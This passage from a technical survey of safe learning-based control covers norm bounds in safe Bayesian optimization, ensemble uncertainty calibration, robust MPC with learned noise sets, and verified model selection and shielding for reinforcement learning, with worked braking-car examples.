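Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical characterizations of the norm and found none that would let a practitioner calculate an upper bound. Some express the norm through the function's values at finitely many points, but these need exact values and in general yield only lower bounds. Others express it through the function's frequencies. These explain why rough functions have large norms, but Fiedler and colleagues know of no practical case in which anyone has used them to turn real prior knowledge into a number. This problem doesn't arise in much of learning theory, which only needs the norm to be finite. A safe learner needs a number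 for its formula before the first experiment, and it can't find one by trial and error because the errors would be the failures it must avoid.

The norm is also hard to judge by intuition because it depends on the kernel as well as the function. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) gives the norm of sin(2πx), for x between −1 and 1, as 4.5, 21.2 and 64.7 under three kernels of increasing smoothness.

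In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) present the argument to control engineers, using the results of the 2024 experiments. They conclude that nobody can currently bound the norm reliably from established engineering knowledge. Theoretical work has largely continued to assume a known bound B on the norm. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) does so and describes the assumption as common in the literature. The theorems are correct, but they give no guarantee to a user who guesses B.

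### Replacing B with a limit on the slope

Fiedler and colleagues' own remedy is LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization). It requires a Lipschitz bound L, which is a limit on how steeply the function can change, and a limit E on the size of the noise. After a reading y at setting x, another setting x′ counts as safe if

y − E − L·|x − x′| ≥ h,

where h is the safety threshold. The true value at x is at least y − E, and on the way to x′ it can drop by at most L times the distance, so the rule can't fail if L and E are correct.

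The same reasoning works for the car. Suppose it measures a deceleration of 6 m/s² at one spot, the measurement is off by at most 0.1 m/s², and the deceleration changes by at most 0.2 m/s² per metre. Then the deceleration must be at least 5 m/s² everywhere within 4.5 m of that spot. This bound involves neither probability nor a norm. LoSBO still uses a Gaussian process to choose the next experiment, but a poor multiplier now only reduces efficiency, so the user can tune it freely.

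LoSBO had no violations in the experiments and found better settings than the algorithm with the correct B. However, Fiedler and colleagues computed L from the true functions and added 10%, so the experiments show how LoSBO performs when its assumptions hold, not how easily a user could meet them. They also have no proof that LoSBO explores enough, and they suspect that it doesn't in some contrived cases. The rule is also weak with noisy sensors because it uses one reading at a time to assess safety, whereas a Gaussian process averages the noise over many.

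Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, object that the Lipschitz constant L and the noise limit E are usually unknown too, and that estimating a Lipschitz constant is itself a delicate problem. This is true, but L and E are easier to reason about than the norm because they have physical units. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe suggest deriving L from physics or a detailed simulation. An engineer can sensibly debate whether grip could change by more than 0.2 m/s² per metre (on a road with patches of ice, it could), but would find it much harder to debate whether the norm is below 10.

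### Estimating B from data

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann keep the norm and try to learn it. The norm of the posterior mean μₜ can be calculated exactly, but it tends to approach the true norm from below as readings accumulate, and underestimating the norm is dangerous. PACSBO instead uses a neural network, trained on artificial functions with known norms, to predict the true norm from the norm of the mean and the density of the readings. The algorithm then generates many random functions that fit the readings and checks whether the prediction exceeds their average norm by a statistical margin. If the prediction keeps failing the check, the algorithm multiplies it by a safety factor chosen by the user.

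The estimate tightens with data. For a function whose true norm is 1, the check required an estimate of at least 5.7 after 5 readings, 3.0 after 20, and 1.7 after 50. In one simulation with a true norm of 2, SafeOpt and PACSBO both began with far too optimistic assumptions. SafeOpt kept its value of 0.4 and ran an unsafe experiment, while PACSBO revised its estimate and stayed safe. PACSBO also tuned the controller of a real Furuta pendulum, which balances on a rotating arm, without a failure in 15 samples.

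Its guarantee assumes that the random functions have, on average, at least as large a norm as the real function. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that one can construct functions for which this is false, particularly if the true norm is very large, the readings are few, and the user has set too narrow a range for the random coefficients. That range is itself a guess about how rough the function might be. The 2024 guarantee also covers only the estimate of the norm, not the safety of the complete algorithm.

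*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) supplies the missing safety proof. The method generates 1,000 random functions that fit the readings, discards a calculated number of those with the largest norms, and uses the largest remaining norm as B. It also estimates separate norms for small regions around the readings, because a single norm for the whole space can be huge due to places the agent will never visit. For example, performance collapses when a controller setting is just past the edge of stability, and that sharp drop would inflate B even for regions where performance changes gradually.

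In a test on 200 artificial functions, the method underestimated the norm twice. It improved the controllers of six simulated robots and vehicles, and of a real Furuta pendulum in 30 experiments, all without a violation. The formal guarantee is weaker than these results. With the settings used, the probability of staying safe throughout is at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, and this bound itself holds with 99% confidence. The guarantee also requires the norm of the real function to be a random draw from the same distribution as the norms of the generated ones. Tokmak and colleagues concede that this assumption is a prior belief about the real function, since that function is fixed and nobody can sample from nature's distribution. The user no longer has to guess B, but has to trust that the random functions resemble the real one. The 200 test functions did resemble the generated ones, since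 both were random sums of kernels.

A 2026 method by Wenzel and colleagues, who include researchers from both sides of this exchange, has a firmer theoretical basis. Any finite set of exact readings gives only a lower bound on the norm, because the smoothest function through the points can't have a larger norm than the true function. As the points become denser, this bound rises toward the true norm at a rate that depends on the function's smoothness. The method measures that rate and extrapolates to estimate an upper bound. In 16 cases with a known answer, the estimate was within 0.6% of the true norm, though in one case it was marginally too low (4.49873 against 4.49880). But the method needs noise-free readings from a dense grid covering the whole space, and all of them must be safe to take. It therefore suits someone who wants to replace a slow controller with a fast approximation and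 can compute the original's output anywhere, but not safe exploration, where the agent can't safely take readings everywhere.

### What neural-network ensembles give up

Even with B settled, Gaussian processes are hard to use on complex robots. Vignola and colleagues prove their safety theorem for Gaussian processes, but on a real remote-controlled race car, with 45 numbers in each observation and 60 decisions per second, they used an ensemble of neural networks. The networks start from different random weights and learn from the same data, and the researchers used the spread of their predictions to measure uncertainty. The car stayed within its safety limit in three training runs, but this is evidence only about this car, because the theorem doesn't cover neural network ensembles.

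The main drawback of replacing a Gaussian process with an ensemble is losing the link between spread and error. For a Gaussian process with a valid B, the true function lies within β standard deviations of the mean, and there is a formula for β. An ensemble has no corresponding multiplier. Its members can also agree where they have no data to support their predictions. Far from its data, a Gaussian process with the kernels used here returns to its prior uncertainty, as it did 15 m from the car's reading. In one experiment in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026), an ensemble's uncertainty instead collapsed in the gaps between clusters of training data.

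Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested the uncertainty estimates of a published dynamics model of a four-legged robot, an ensemble of five networks. Over forecasts of 100 steps, or two seconds, the ensemble's spread had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the actual error, but the errors were far larger than the spread implied. In a calibrated model with normal errors, 68% of true values would lie within one standard deviation of the prediction, but only 4.6% did. One reason is that the software feeds every member the average prediction at each step, which prevents their disagreements from building up over time. When each member continued from its own predictions, that share rose to 33%. The members also share most of their network, which limits how much they can disagree. Even one step ahead, the errors were too large for the spread.

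The original model uses the spread to discourage a policy from entering states where the model's predictions are uncertain, so it may be enough for the spread to be larger where the errors are larger. A pessimistic safety rule needs the actual size of the error. If the stated range is a tenth of the true one, a car that brakes for the worst case in that range can still hit the wall. Singh tried multiplying the spread by a correction factor fitted on other recordings of the same robot. This restored the expected 68% coverage at one standard deviation but not the 95% at two, so the large errors that cause accidents were still more common than the model implied. The study covers one robot, one gait and one data set.

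Even the ranking can fail with models that learn from camera images. Such a model compresses each image into a short list of numbers and predicts how these will change. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) examined a widely used type on four simulated tasks. When they started it from an unfamiliar situation, its predictions tended to drift back toward familiar ones, where the ensemble members agree. The reported uncertainty then shrank while the predictions moved further from what the simulated robot was doing. The familiar situations sometimes also had high rewards, so the model could overestimate the reward while reporting low uncertainty.

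*Kernel-based guarantees for nonlinear parametric models in Bayesian optimization* (2026) tries to provide a theoretical guarantee for other models with adjustable parameters, including neural networks, by deriving error bounds like those for Gaussian processes. It assumes that some setting of the parameters describes the real system correctly, so the user must again rely on an assumption that the data can't confirm.

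## Updating bounded-error models inside a predictive controller

The safety proofs for Gaussian processes need a bound on the norm of an unknown function, which engineers have no reliable way to choose. Another approach makes the simpler assumption that each prediction of the dynamics model is off by at most a fixed amount. If this bound is correct, a controller that plans for the worst error within it is certain to satisfy its constraints. But here too, an update can leave the controller without any safe plan, even when it makes the error estimate more accurate.

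### Planning with room for error

Model predictive control (MPC) makes a new plan at every step. In the standard form, which Kungurtsev, Di Frenna and colleagues (2026) set out in *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems*, the controller measures the current state s and looks for actions u₀, …, u_{N−1} and resulting states x₀, …, x_N that minimize

V(x_N) + Σₖ F(xₖ, uₖ),

subject to x₀ = s, xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ) and h(xₖ, uₖ) ≤ 0. Here F is the cost of one step, V estimates the cost after the plan ends, f is the dynamics model and h is the constraint function. The controller carries out only u₀, then measures the new state and plans again.

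Robust MPC allows for errors in the model. Zanon and Gros use a linear dynamics model, xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ + b, and treat any difference between its prediction and the real next state as noise from a bounded set W, the noise set. A feedback matrix K steers the system back toward the plan after a disturbance. The possible deviations from the plan after k steps form a set Eₖ, with E₀ = {0} and

Eₖ₊₁ = (A − BK)Eₖ + W.

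These sets, placed around the planned states, form a tube that contains every possible trajectory. The whole tube must satisfy the constraints, so the controller tightens the limits on the planned states by the largest deviation in the tube.

Suppose the state is a single number that must not exceed 1, the feedback halves any deviation at each step, and the noise is at most 0.2. The largest deviation is 0.2 after one step, 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.3 after two and 0.35 after three, and it approaches 0.2/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4. The limit on the planned state therefore tightens from 1 towards 0.6 over a long plan.

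The controller also requires the last planned state to lie in a terminal set, where a simple feedback rule can keep the system within the constraints forever under any noise in W. The terminal set is a part of the safe set that is comparatively easy to compute. For the car, it could consist of states in which the car has stopped in front of the wall.

With a terminal set, the controller has recursive feasibility, meaning that if it has a safe plan now, it will have one at every later step. After the first action, the system is still in the tube, so the rest of the old plan remains valid. Adding one step of the terminal feedback rule brings the plan back to full length. The controller may find a better plan, but it can always use this one. *Guaranteed Robust Nonlinear MPC via Disturbance Feedback* (2025) proves the same property for nonlinear systems, also with a terminal set that the system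 cannot leave. Zanon and Gros point out that their proof applies only while the controller's parameters stay fixed, so recursive feasibility has to be checked again after every update.

### The same readings can shrink one set and enlarge another

Set-membership identification keeps every model that is consistent with the data and an error bound. Suppose the car's deceleration in each stop is b + w, where b is a constant between 4.5 and 7.5 m/s² and w varies from stop to stop by at most 0.5 m/s² in either direction. The deceleration can then be anywhere from 4 to 8 m/s², as in the original example, and the car may need up to 12.5 m to stop from 10 m/s. If a test stop gives 5.5 m/s², b must lie between 5 and 6 m/s², because any other value would require w to exceed its bound.

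An engineer who does not know the bound on w might instead fix b at 6 and estimate the noise from the readings. The table shows both approaches over the same three stops.

| Reading (m/s²) | Possible b if the noise bound is 0.5 | Distance needed | Noise seen so far if b is fixed at 6 | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 4.5 to 7.5 | 12.5 m | None | Unknown |
| 5.5 | 5.0 to 6.0 | 11.1 m | −0.5 | 9.1 m |
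| 6.1 | 5.6 to 6.0 | 9.8 m | −0.5 to 0.1 | 9.1 m |
| 5.2 | 5.6 to 5.7 | 9.8 m | −0.8 to 0.1 | 9.6 m |

The last reading is lower than the others. If the noise bound is known, this reading narrows the range for b and leaves the required distance unchanged. If b is fixed instead, the noise must be stronger than it appeared from the earlier readings, so the required distance grows. A car travelling at 10 m/s and 9.3 m from the wall met the old requirement of 9.1 m but does not meet the new one. The old requirement was never well founded because it was based on two readings.

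### Shrinking the model set under a known noise bound

Petrenz, Köhler and Borrelli (2025), in *Robust MPC for Uncertain Linear Systems*, use the shrinking update for linear systems with several unknown constants θ. After each step, the controller discards every θ for which the observed transition would have required noise outside the known set D:

Θₜ = Θₜ₋₁ ∩ { θ : xₜ − A_θ xₜ₋₁ − B_θ uₜ₋₁ ∈ D }.

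This set can gain faces as data accumulate, which slows planning. They therefore enclose it in a cube computed from a moving window of recent observations (ten in their experiments). The cube always contains the true θ, but it is usually larger than the exact set, which makes the controller more cautious. Each new cube lies inside the previous one, so the rest of the old plan remains safe after an update. Prajapat and colleagues use the same reasoning with Gaussian processes, where the ending of an old plan stays valid because their known safe set only grows.

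According to Petrenz and colleagues, a 2013 method by Aswani and others used one model for safety and another for performance, and adapted only the performance model. Later methods shrank the model set itself. One from 2019 had to handle more variables and constraints over time, while two others from that year kept the amount of computation fixed.

Petrenz and colleagues extend one of these to repeated tasks. Their controller adds the predicted tubes from earlier runs to its terminal set, so a new plan can stop once it reaches a state from which an earlier plan continued safely. They tested this on a simulated weight on a spring with uncertain stiffness and damping. The controller had to move the weight 4 units without overshooting by more than 0.2.

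The earlier method needed to plan at least 22 steps ahead to find any safe plan. With 25 steps, its cost on the last of 20 runs was 159. The new method reached 140 with 12 steps and less than a third of the computation time, while a controller that knew the constants would have reached 135. Since both methods shrank the model set, most of the gain probably comes from the learned terminal set and terminal cost. The new method needs a safe trajectory for the entire task before it starts. The test also kept the disturbance constant throughout, at half the permitted size.

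Other recent methods extend these proofs to different kinds of systems. *An adaptive extension to robust data-driven predictive control under parametric uncertainty* (2025) lets the model change during operation as long as it stays inside a known convex hull of models that the controller already accounts for. *Adaptive Output Feedback MPC with Guaranteed Stability and Robustness* (2025) proves recursive feasibility for a controller that has to estimate the state. *Data-Driven Robust MPC for Unknown Nonlinear Systems via Set-Membership Learning* (2026) plans for the worst-case cost over a set of models that fit the data.

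All of this depends on the error bound holding. *Data-Driven Sparse Identification and Robust Tube-Based Predictive Control for Multivariable Chaotic Systems* (2026), for instance, proves that its controller always has a plan for every model error within an assumed bound, but the theorem doesn't cover larger errors. Its guarantee about actuator limits also needs a separate check unless a calculated bound on the input is low enough.

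### Reinforcement learning under a safe-design constraint

Zanon and Gros consider the case where the noise set is unknown. They use a robust MPC controller as the policy and let reinforcement learning adjust its parameters θ, which can include the cost function, the feedback matrix K and the shape of the noise set. For given parameters, let V_θ(s) be the cost of the best plan from state s, and Q_θ(s, a) the cost of the best plan that begins with action a. After a transition from s to s′ with cost ℓ, Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, changes θ to reduce

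(ℓ(s, a) + γV_θ(s′) − Q_θ(s, a))².

The formula is the squared difference between the cost the controller predicted and a better-informed estimate made one step later. Nothing in it enforces safety. A smaller noise set loosens the limits on the plan, so learning based only on cost can shrink the set too far.

They therefore add a "safe-design constraint", which requires the updated parameters to cover every transition observed so far. The controller computes the noise in each transition as wₖ = sₖ₊₁ − (Asₖ + Baₖ + b). If the noise set consists of all w with Mw ≤ m, where M is a matrix and m a vector, then every stored wₖ must satisfy Mwₖ ≤ m. Learning can still reshape the set, but it cannot exclude any stored wₖ.

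Systems that take many measurements per second would soon accumulate too many of these constraints. But a convex set that contains the outermost noise samples also contains everything between them, so the controller stores only the corners of the samples' convex hull. If the noise has ranged from −0.2 to 0.2, the controller can discard a new sample of 0.1 without losing any information about the constraint. For each new sample, it solves a small linear program to check whether the sample lies inside the hull. The number of corners can still grow indefinitely, though more slowly than the data.

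The hull would be the tightest possible noise set, but its many faces would make the tightened limits slow to compute. Zanon and Gros use a simpler shape and use reinforcement learning to choose where it should fit closely. A loose fit does little harm in directions that do not affect the task.

To explore safely, the controller adds a random term to the cost of the first action without changing the constraints. It can then try unusual actions, but only those that begin a safe plan. The probability of any constraint violation during the whole process is at most 1 − η, where η, as before, is the probability that the estimated set of next states is complete. Zanon and Gros acknowledge that η is difficult to compute in general, so users may not be able to calculate this bound.

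Two simulations tested the method. In one, an object had to follow a target position that moved to the edge of the permitted region. The real noise set was an octagon, and the controller had to approximate it with a four-sided shape. At first, learning shrank a cautious initial estimate. When the position limit began to matter at step 34, the shape changed to fit the octagon more closely at the top right and more loosely at the bottom left. This reduced the tightening of the position limit by about 0.019, on a region extending from −1 to 1. The convex hull of the samples had 28 sides, compared with four for the learned shape.

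The other simulation controlled an evaporator, a nonlinear process whose incoming flow and temperatures vary randomly. Without noise, the cheapest way to run it is at a concentration of 25, which is the lower limit, so a better noise estimate could let the controller operate closer to the optimum. Over 10,000 samples, the learned noise set became larger but fitted the data better at the top left. Together with changes to K, this moved the terminal set towards the cheapest operating point. The results don't show how much money this would save.

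The evaporator also shows a weakness of treating model error as noise. The linear model is accurate near the point where the engineers derived it and less accurate elsewhere, so the apparent noise depends on where the process is operating. The method stores only the noise values, so it cannot account for this dependence. If learning moves the process to a new region, the old samples may not represent the errors there.

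### When a surprise leaves no safe plan

In the earlier example, the system's state must not exceed 1. With noise of up to 0.2, a plan that ends at 0.55 respects the tightened limit of 0.6. The controller then observes a noise value of 0.3. The largest deviation grows to 0.3/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6, so the limit on the planned state falls to 0.4 and the old plan is no longer valid. If the system held its planned state at 0.55 while the noise stayed at 0.3, the real state would approach 1.15.

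Another plan may end below 0.4, but the usual proof of recursive feasibility relies on the old plan, so it can no longer guarantee that one exists. Suppose the actuator can lower the planned state by only 0.05 per step and the old plan was already doing so. Getting from 0.55 to 0.4 takes three more steps. If the plan cannot be extended, the controller has no solution and an ordinary MPC program returns no action, even though the update made its noise set more accurate.

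For updates that the learner chooses, Zanon and Gros suggest adopting new parameters only if the controller can find a plan with them from the current state. The learner can also take smaller steps until such a plan exists, or include this condition in the learning problem. Once the new controller has a plan, the usual proof applies again from that point. This slows learning, since the learner may have to reject good parameters because the controller cannot find a plan with them from the current state.

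This check is necessary even if every individual policy is safe. Kungurtsev and colleagues warn that a sequence of safe policies is not necessarily safe. One policy may take the system to a state that it can handle but its successor cannot.

The learner cannot reject a surprising noise sample in the same way, because the sample shows that the old noise set is too small. Zanon and Gros enlarge the set immediately and soften the state constraints. A planned state may exceed its tightened limit by some amount σ, but each unit of excess adds a large penalty to the cost. If the penalty is large enough, the controller behaves exactly as before when a fully safe plan exists and otherwise minimizes the weighted excess. In the example, a plan ending at 0.55 would have a final excess of 0.15.

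Softening the constraints ensures that the controller can always compute an action, but it does not ensure safety. If the noise is unfavourable, the real state may exceed 1 before the system returns to a region where a safe plan exists. Zanon and Gros expect safety to recover quickly in most cases, but they do not bound how long it takes. They had no feasibility problems when updating the parameters in their simulations.

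Gao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC*, estimate how often a surprise can occur. They assume a known linear model and a known but overly cautious noise set. From an initial collection of samples, their controller computes a smaller set, and it enlarges this whenever a new sample falls outside, without ever going beyond the cautious set. If the samples are independent, the chance ε that a new one falls outside is at most

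ε = (1/n) · (e/(e − 1)) · (n_x + n_v + ln(1/δ)),

with confidence 1 − δ. Here n is the number of initial samples, n_x the number of state components, n_v the number of faces of the cautious set, and e ≈ 2.718. If the controller has a plan now, it also has one at the next step with probability at least 1 − ε.

They simulated one vehicle following another, with δ = 5%. The formula gives ε = 17% for 100 initial samples and 0.17% for 10,000. Even at ε = 0.17%, the chance that no sample falls outside the set in 1,000 steps could be as low as 0.9983¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 18%. Still, the controller had a plan at every step in all 300 test runs, 100 for each of three sample sizes. One reason may be that a sample just outside the set does not necessarily invalidate the plan.

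The cautious set would have avoided the problem because it never needs to grow. But a conventional controller using it could not find a plan from two starting states where the learning controller succeeded. Requiring a backup plan that is safe for the cautious set would bring back the same restriction. *Probabilistically safe and efficient model-based reinforcement learning* (2025) also derives a sample-size formula for a learning MPC controller, but calls its applicability "arguably limited".

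### Why the linear model stays fixed

So far the learner has changed the noise set but not the matrices A and B. Zanon and Gros could include these among the learned parameters, but storing the convex hull would then no longer be enough. Changing A to Ã and B to B̃ changes the noise in an old transition by (A − Ã)s + (B − B̃)a, which depends on that transition's state s and action a. The controller would have to store every transition in full and recompute its noise at each update.

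For example, suppose a model predicts that the state stays the same, so A = 1. The system has moved from 0 to 0.1, from 0 to −0.1, and from 2 to 2.05. The noise values are 0.1, −0.1 and 0.05, and the controller discards the last because it lies between the other two. If learning changes A to 0.9, the first two values stay the same, but the last becomes 2.05 − 1.8 = 0.25. The discarded transition now determines the upper end of the noise set. Changing only the constant b is harmless because it shifts every noise value by the same amount, so the discarded value stays between the other two.

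A controller can perform well with a fixed model. Kungurtsev and colleagues describe a theorem by Gros and Zanon that MPC can produce the optimal policy even with an inaccurate dynamics model, if the cost and constraints are flexible enough to compensate. Zanon and Gros do not expect a controller with few parameters to be flexible enough in practice. They suggest keeping a fixed model for safety and adding one or more adjustable models to predict cost, much like the two-model method of 2013.

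Airaldi, De Schutter and Dabiri (2022), in *Learning safety in model-based Reinforcement Learning using MPC and Gaussian Processes*, object that a fixed linear model can also compromise safety if the real system is strongly nonlinear. Their method lets the model change and learns directly which controller parameters are safe. After each episode of T steps, it records

z(θ) = max over t = 1, …, T of h(xₜ, π_θ(xₜ)),

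which is positive if the controller violated the constraint at any step. A Gaussian process then predicts z for parameters that the controller has not tried. With predicted mean μ(θ) and standard deviation σ(θ), an update is acceptable if

μ(θ) + Φ⁻¹(β)σ(θ) ≤ 0,

where β is the required probability of safety and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With several constraints, each has its own Gaussian process. For β = 0.9, the multiplier is about 1.28, even less than the fixed values of 2 and 3 that Fiedler and colleagues criticized. The prediction also assumes that nothing except θ affects safety, so each episode has to repeat the same task under similar conditions.

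Early on, there may be no parameters that meet the requirement. If so, the algorithm lowers β until it finds some. This lets learning continue, but it weakens the safety requirement when the predictions are least reliable. Airaldi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that the algorithm can still fail to find an acceptable update for any β.

The method was tested on a simulated quadrotor in wind. All eight physical constants in its model were wrong by about 20%, and the learner could adjust only two of them, gravity and thrust, along with an extra safety margin. It chose values to improve flight rather than model accuracy, so the learned "gravity" may be far from the real value. Over 50 episodes, averaged across 100 simulations, two versions of the method had 57% and 64% fewer unsafe episodes than the same learner without the Gaussian process. One version began with no data and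 the other with five examples from earlier simulations. The version without data had to lower β substantially at the start, while the version with five examples largely avoided this.

All the learners, including the one without the safety mechanism, ended up about 20% worse than a controller with a perfect model, but the two safer versions reached that level faster. The safer versions still violated constraints during learning, and they learned where the safe parameters end partly from those violations. The method therefore suits a simulator, or a machine that can tolerate some failures, better than a system that must be safe from its first episode.

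## Choosing among formally verified models at run time

A predictive controller recomputes its limits after each update and may then have no safe plan left. An alternative is to prove safety in advance for every model the agent might need, so that the agent only has to use data to choose among them. Fulton and Platzer (2019) do this with machine-checked proofs in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*. Engineers prepare a list of candidate dynamics models, each with a controller and a proof that the controller is safe if the model is true. During operation, the agent rules out the models that its observations contradict.

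### A model, a controller and a proof

Each candidate is a hybrid program, which combines discrete control decisions with differential equations for the physical motion. The statement to prove has the form

init → [(ctrl; plant)*] safe.

It means that if the system starts in a state that satisfies init, it will satisfy safe after any number of rounds in which the controller ctrl picks an action and the system then follows the equations plant for some time. For the car, ctrl chooses between braking and coasting, plant describes how distance and speed change, and safe is d ≥ 0. The controller usually permits several actions, and reinforcement learning chooses among them.

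The proof uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, still holds after every round, and implies safety. For the car, this is d ≥ v²/(2b), the same formula that defined its safe set. Fulton and Platzer give the invariant for a similar example in a short proof script, and the theorem prover KeYmaera X works out and checks the rest of the proof.

A verification-preserving model update takes a model and its proof script and produces a new model with a script that proves it safe. The simplest update replaces an unknown braking strength with a measured value in the equations, the controller and the proof. Another adds a disturbance to the equations, which requires wider margins in the controller and changes to the proof. A third makes a stationary obstacle move in a circle, so the controller must keep clear of the whole circle. A fourth needs no initial model. It learns linear equations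 from earlier runs, then derives a controller and a proof from them.

The ModelPlex tool turns each verified model into two checks that are fast enough to run during operation. The controller monitor checks whether the model's controller permits a proposed action. The model monitor then checks whether the resulting transition is consistent with the model.

### The μlearning loop

Fulton and Platzer's algorithm, μlearning, repeats three steps:

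1. Remove every model whose model monitor rejects the last transition.
2. Find the actions that the controller monitors of all remaining models permit.
3. Let any reinforcement learning algorithm choose one of these actions, carry it out and learn from the result.

This is a pessimistic rule for a finite set of models. Suppose the car's brakes slow it at a constant 4, 6 or 8 m/s². The car is travelling at 10 m/s, 16 m from the wall, and chooses every half second whether to brake or coast. Coasting for the next half second would leave it 11 m from the wall.

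| Candidate strength | Distance needed to stop from 10 m/s | Coasting permitted? | Predicted speed after braking for half a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 12.5 m | No | 8 m/s |
| 6 m/s² | 8.3 m | Yes | 7 m/s |
| 8 m/s² | 6.3 m | Yes | 6 m/s |

One model forbids coasting, so the car brakes. Its speed falls to 7 m/s, which rules out the models in the first and last rows and leaves only the 6 m/s² model. On its next approach at 10 m/s, the car is allowed to coast at 16 m.

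The safety proof assumes that some model m* on the initial list describes the real system correctly. Fulton and Platzer show by induction that at every step the state is safe and m* is still on the list. Both hold at the start by assumption. If both hold at step i, the next action must pass every remaining controller monitor, including that of m*, so the agent doesn't need to know which model is m*. The real system then moves as m* allows, so the proof for m* covers the whole run up to step i + 1, and the new state is safe. Because m* allows the transition, its model monitor accepts it and m* stays on the list.

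### Experiments that remove false models

If the car had been able to coast, it would have learned nothing about its brakes, because all three models predict the same speed when it coasts. An active version of μlearning therefore sometimes requires an action for which the models' predictions differ.

Fulton and Platzer prove that, with probability 1, this version eventually leaves only m*, provided that two conditions hold. First, in every state and for each false model, there must be an action that all the models permit and whose outcome would contradict that model. This condition is strict. A parked car, for example, fails it because the car cannot test its brakes until it moves. Second, the agent must make such eliminations with some fixed probability between 0 and 1.

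Without the condition, an experiment that removes one model can make it impossible to remove another. In Fulton and Platzer's counterexample, the agent can set an object's position to 0 or 1, but only at the start. In the three candidate models, the object stays still, moves at speed 5, or moves at a speed equal to its position. Starting it at 0 can rule out speed 5, but the other two models both predict that it stays at 0, so the agent can never tell them apart. Starting it at 1 would have distinguished all three.

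### Cruise control and a crosswalk

The first test was a simulated cruise control task in which a car had to avoid hitting the one in front. An unknown factor scaled the cars' relative acceleration and took a new random value in each of 1,000 training episodes. The baseline was Justified Speculative Control, Fulton and Platzer's 2018 method, which relies on a single model and offers no guarantees when that model is wrong. μlearning had no safety violations and 204 fewer crashes than the earlier method, and it earned a substantially higher total reward.

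In the second test, a car had to cross an intersection with another car in it and then avoid a pedestrian, who might stay on the sidewalk or step into a crosswalk. A model that is false at the intersection may be true at the crosswalk, so the agent restores the full list of models when it moves to the next subtask. This is safe only if every possible end state of one subtask is a safe starting state for the next. Fulton and Platzer report no violations but give no figures for this task.

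In both tests, the list of candidate models included the correct one, so the results confirm the theorem but don't show how often an engineer's list would include it. The researchers also translated the monitors into Python by hand, a step that the proofs don't cover.

### What the list must contain

If the car's real braking strength is 5 m/s², half a second of braking reduces its speed to 7.5 m/s, which contradicts all three models and leaves the list empty. Every action then trivially satisfies "all remaining models", so the published algorithm would permit anything, including accelerating towards the wall. A real system needs a separate response to this case. A strength of 3 m/s² is worse, because the car could first brake at 12.5 m from the wall when it needs 16.7 m to stop, so the contradiction would appear too late to prevent a collision.

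Noise can have the same effect as a missing model. If the speedometer reads 7.1 instead of 7 m/s, an exact model of the true brake looks false. The models must therefore allow for measurement error, which makes them harder to tell apart. With errors of up to 0.6 m/s, a reading of 7.5 would leave both 4 and 6 m/s² as candidates. The monitors must also be exact. Fulton and Platzer define a model monitor so that the model can explain every transition the monitor accepts. The induction also requires the monitor to accept every transition the model can explain, or it might reject the true model.

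Choosing among models at run time also assumes that some action is always safe under every remaining model. For the car, braking satisfies this assumption if the car can stop in time even under the model with the weakest brakes. But suppose an obstacle is too close for the car to stop under any model, the car can only get past on the left, and one of the two remaining models has the steering reversed. Then no action is safe under both models, even though each has a safe action of its own. The individual proofs cannot rule this out because each covers only one model.

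Finally, the list has to be ready in advance. Fulton and Platzer consider updates easiest at design time because of the computation they take. Lists also grow quickly with the number of unknown quantities. Four quantities with ten possible values each give 10,000 models.

### One proof with adjustable bounds

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the list with a single proof that contains adjustable bounds. In one example, a train receives a commanded acceleration u, but its real acceleration is θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. If θ is at least θ₁, φ is at most φ₁ and the strongest braking command is −B, the train can decelerate at a rate of at least θ₁B − φ₁. The controller assumes this worst case, and measurements during operation tighten θ₁ and φ₁.

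Engineers must prove that tighter bounds can only make the invariant more permissive. An update therefore cannot leave a previously acceptable state without a safe action, although it could with the predictive controllers.

The measurements may contain random noise. Suppose the car takes readings of a constant deceleration with normal noise of standard deviation 0.2 m/s², and the permitted chance of error is one in a million. The car can infer from a single reading of 6 m/s² that the deceleration is at least about 5.05 m/s², while 25 readings with the same average raise this bound to 5.81 m/s². Each inference uses up part of a total safety budget ε, and the probability of ever violating the constraint is at most ε. When the budget runs out, the bounds stop improving, but the agent can continue safely.

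The agent must decide how to weight the readings without seeing their values, and it may not reuse a reading at a later control step. Otherwise it could keep only the most favourable readings. The Gaussian process bounds discussed earlier do not need this restriction because they hold simultaneously at all updates.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on simulated trains, a robot looking for a bridge at night, and an aircraft avoiding another that might or might not cooperate. The shielded agents never crashed. The table shows the average number of crashes during training for agents without a shield, and the final reward with no shield, with adaptive bounds, and with fixed bounds.

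| Task | Crashes without a shield | Reward, no shield | Reward, adaptive bounds | Reward, fixed bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 111 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Train, irregular tracks | 103 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Train, regular tracks | 94 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Finding the bridge | 326 | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 |
| Aircraft | 987 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

Adaptation recovered much of the reward lost with a fixed shield, and shielding added at most 15% to the computation. The true system no longer has to be on a list, but it must fit the form of the equations, and the engineers must know how the noise behaves. For a track of unknown slope, they also need a limit on how fast the slope can change.

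### Shields learned from data

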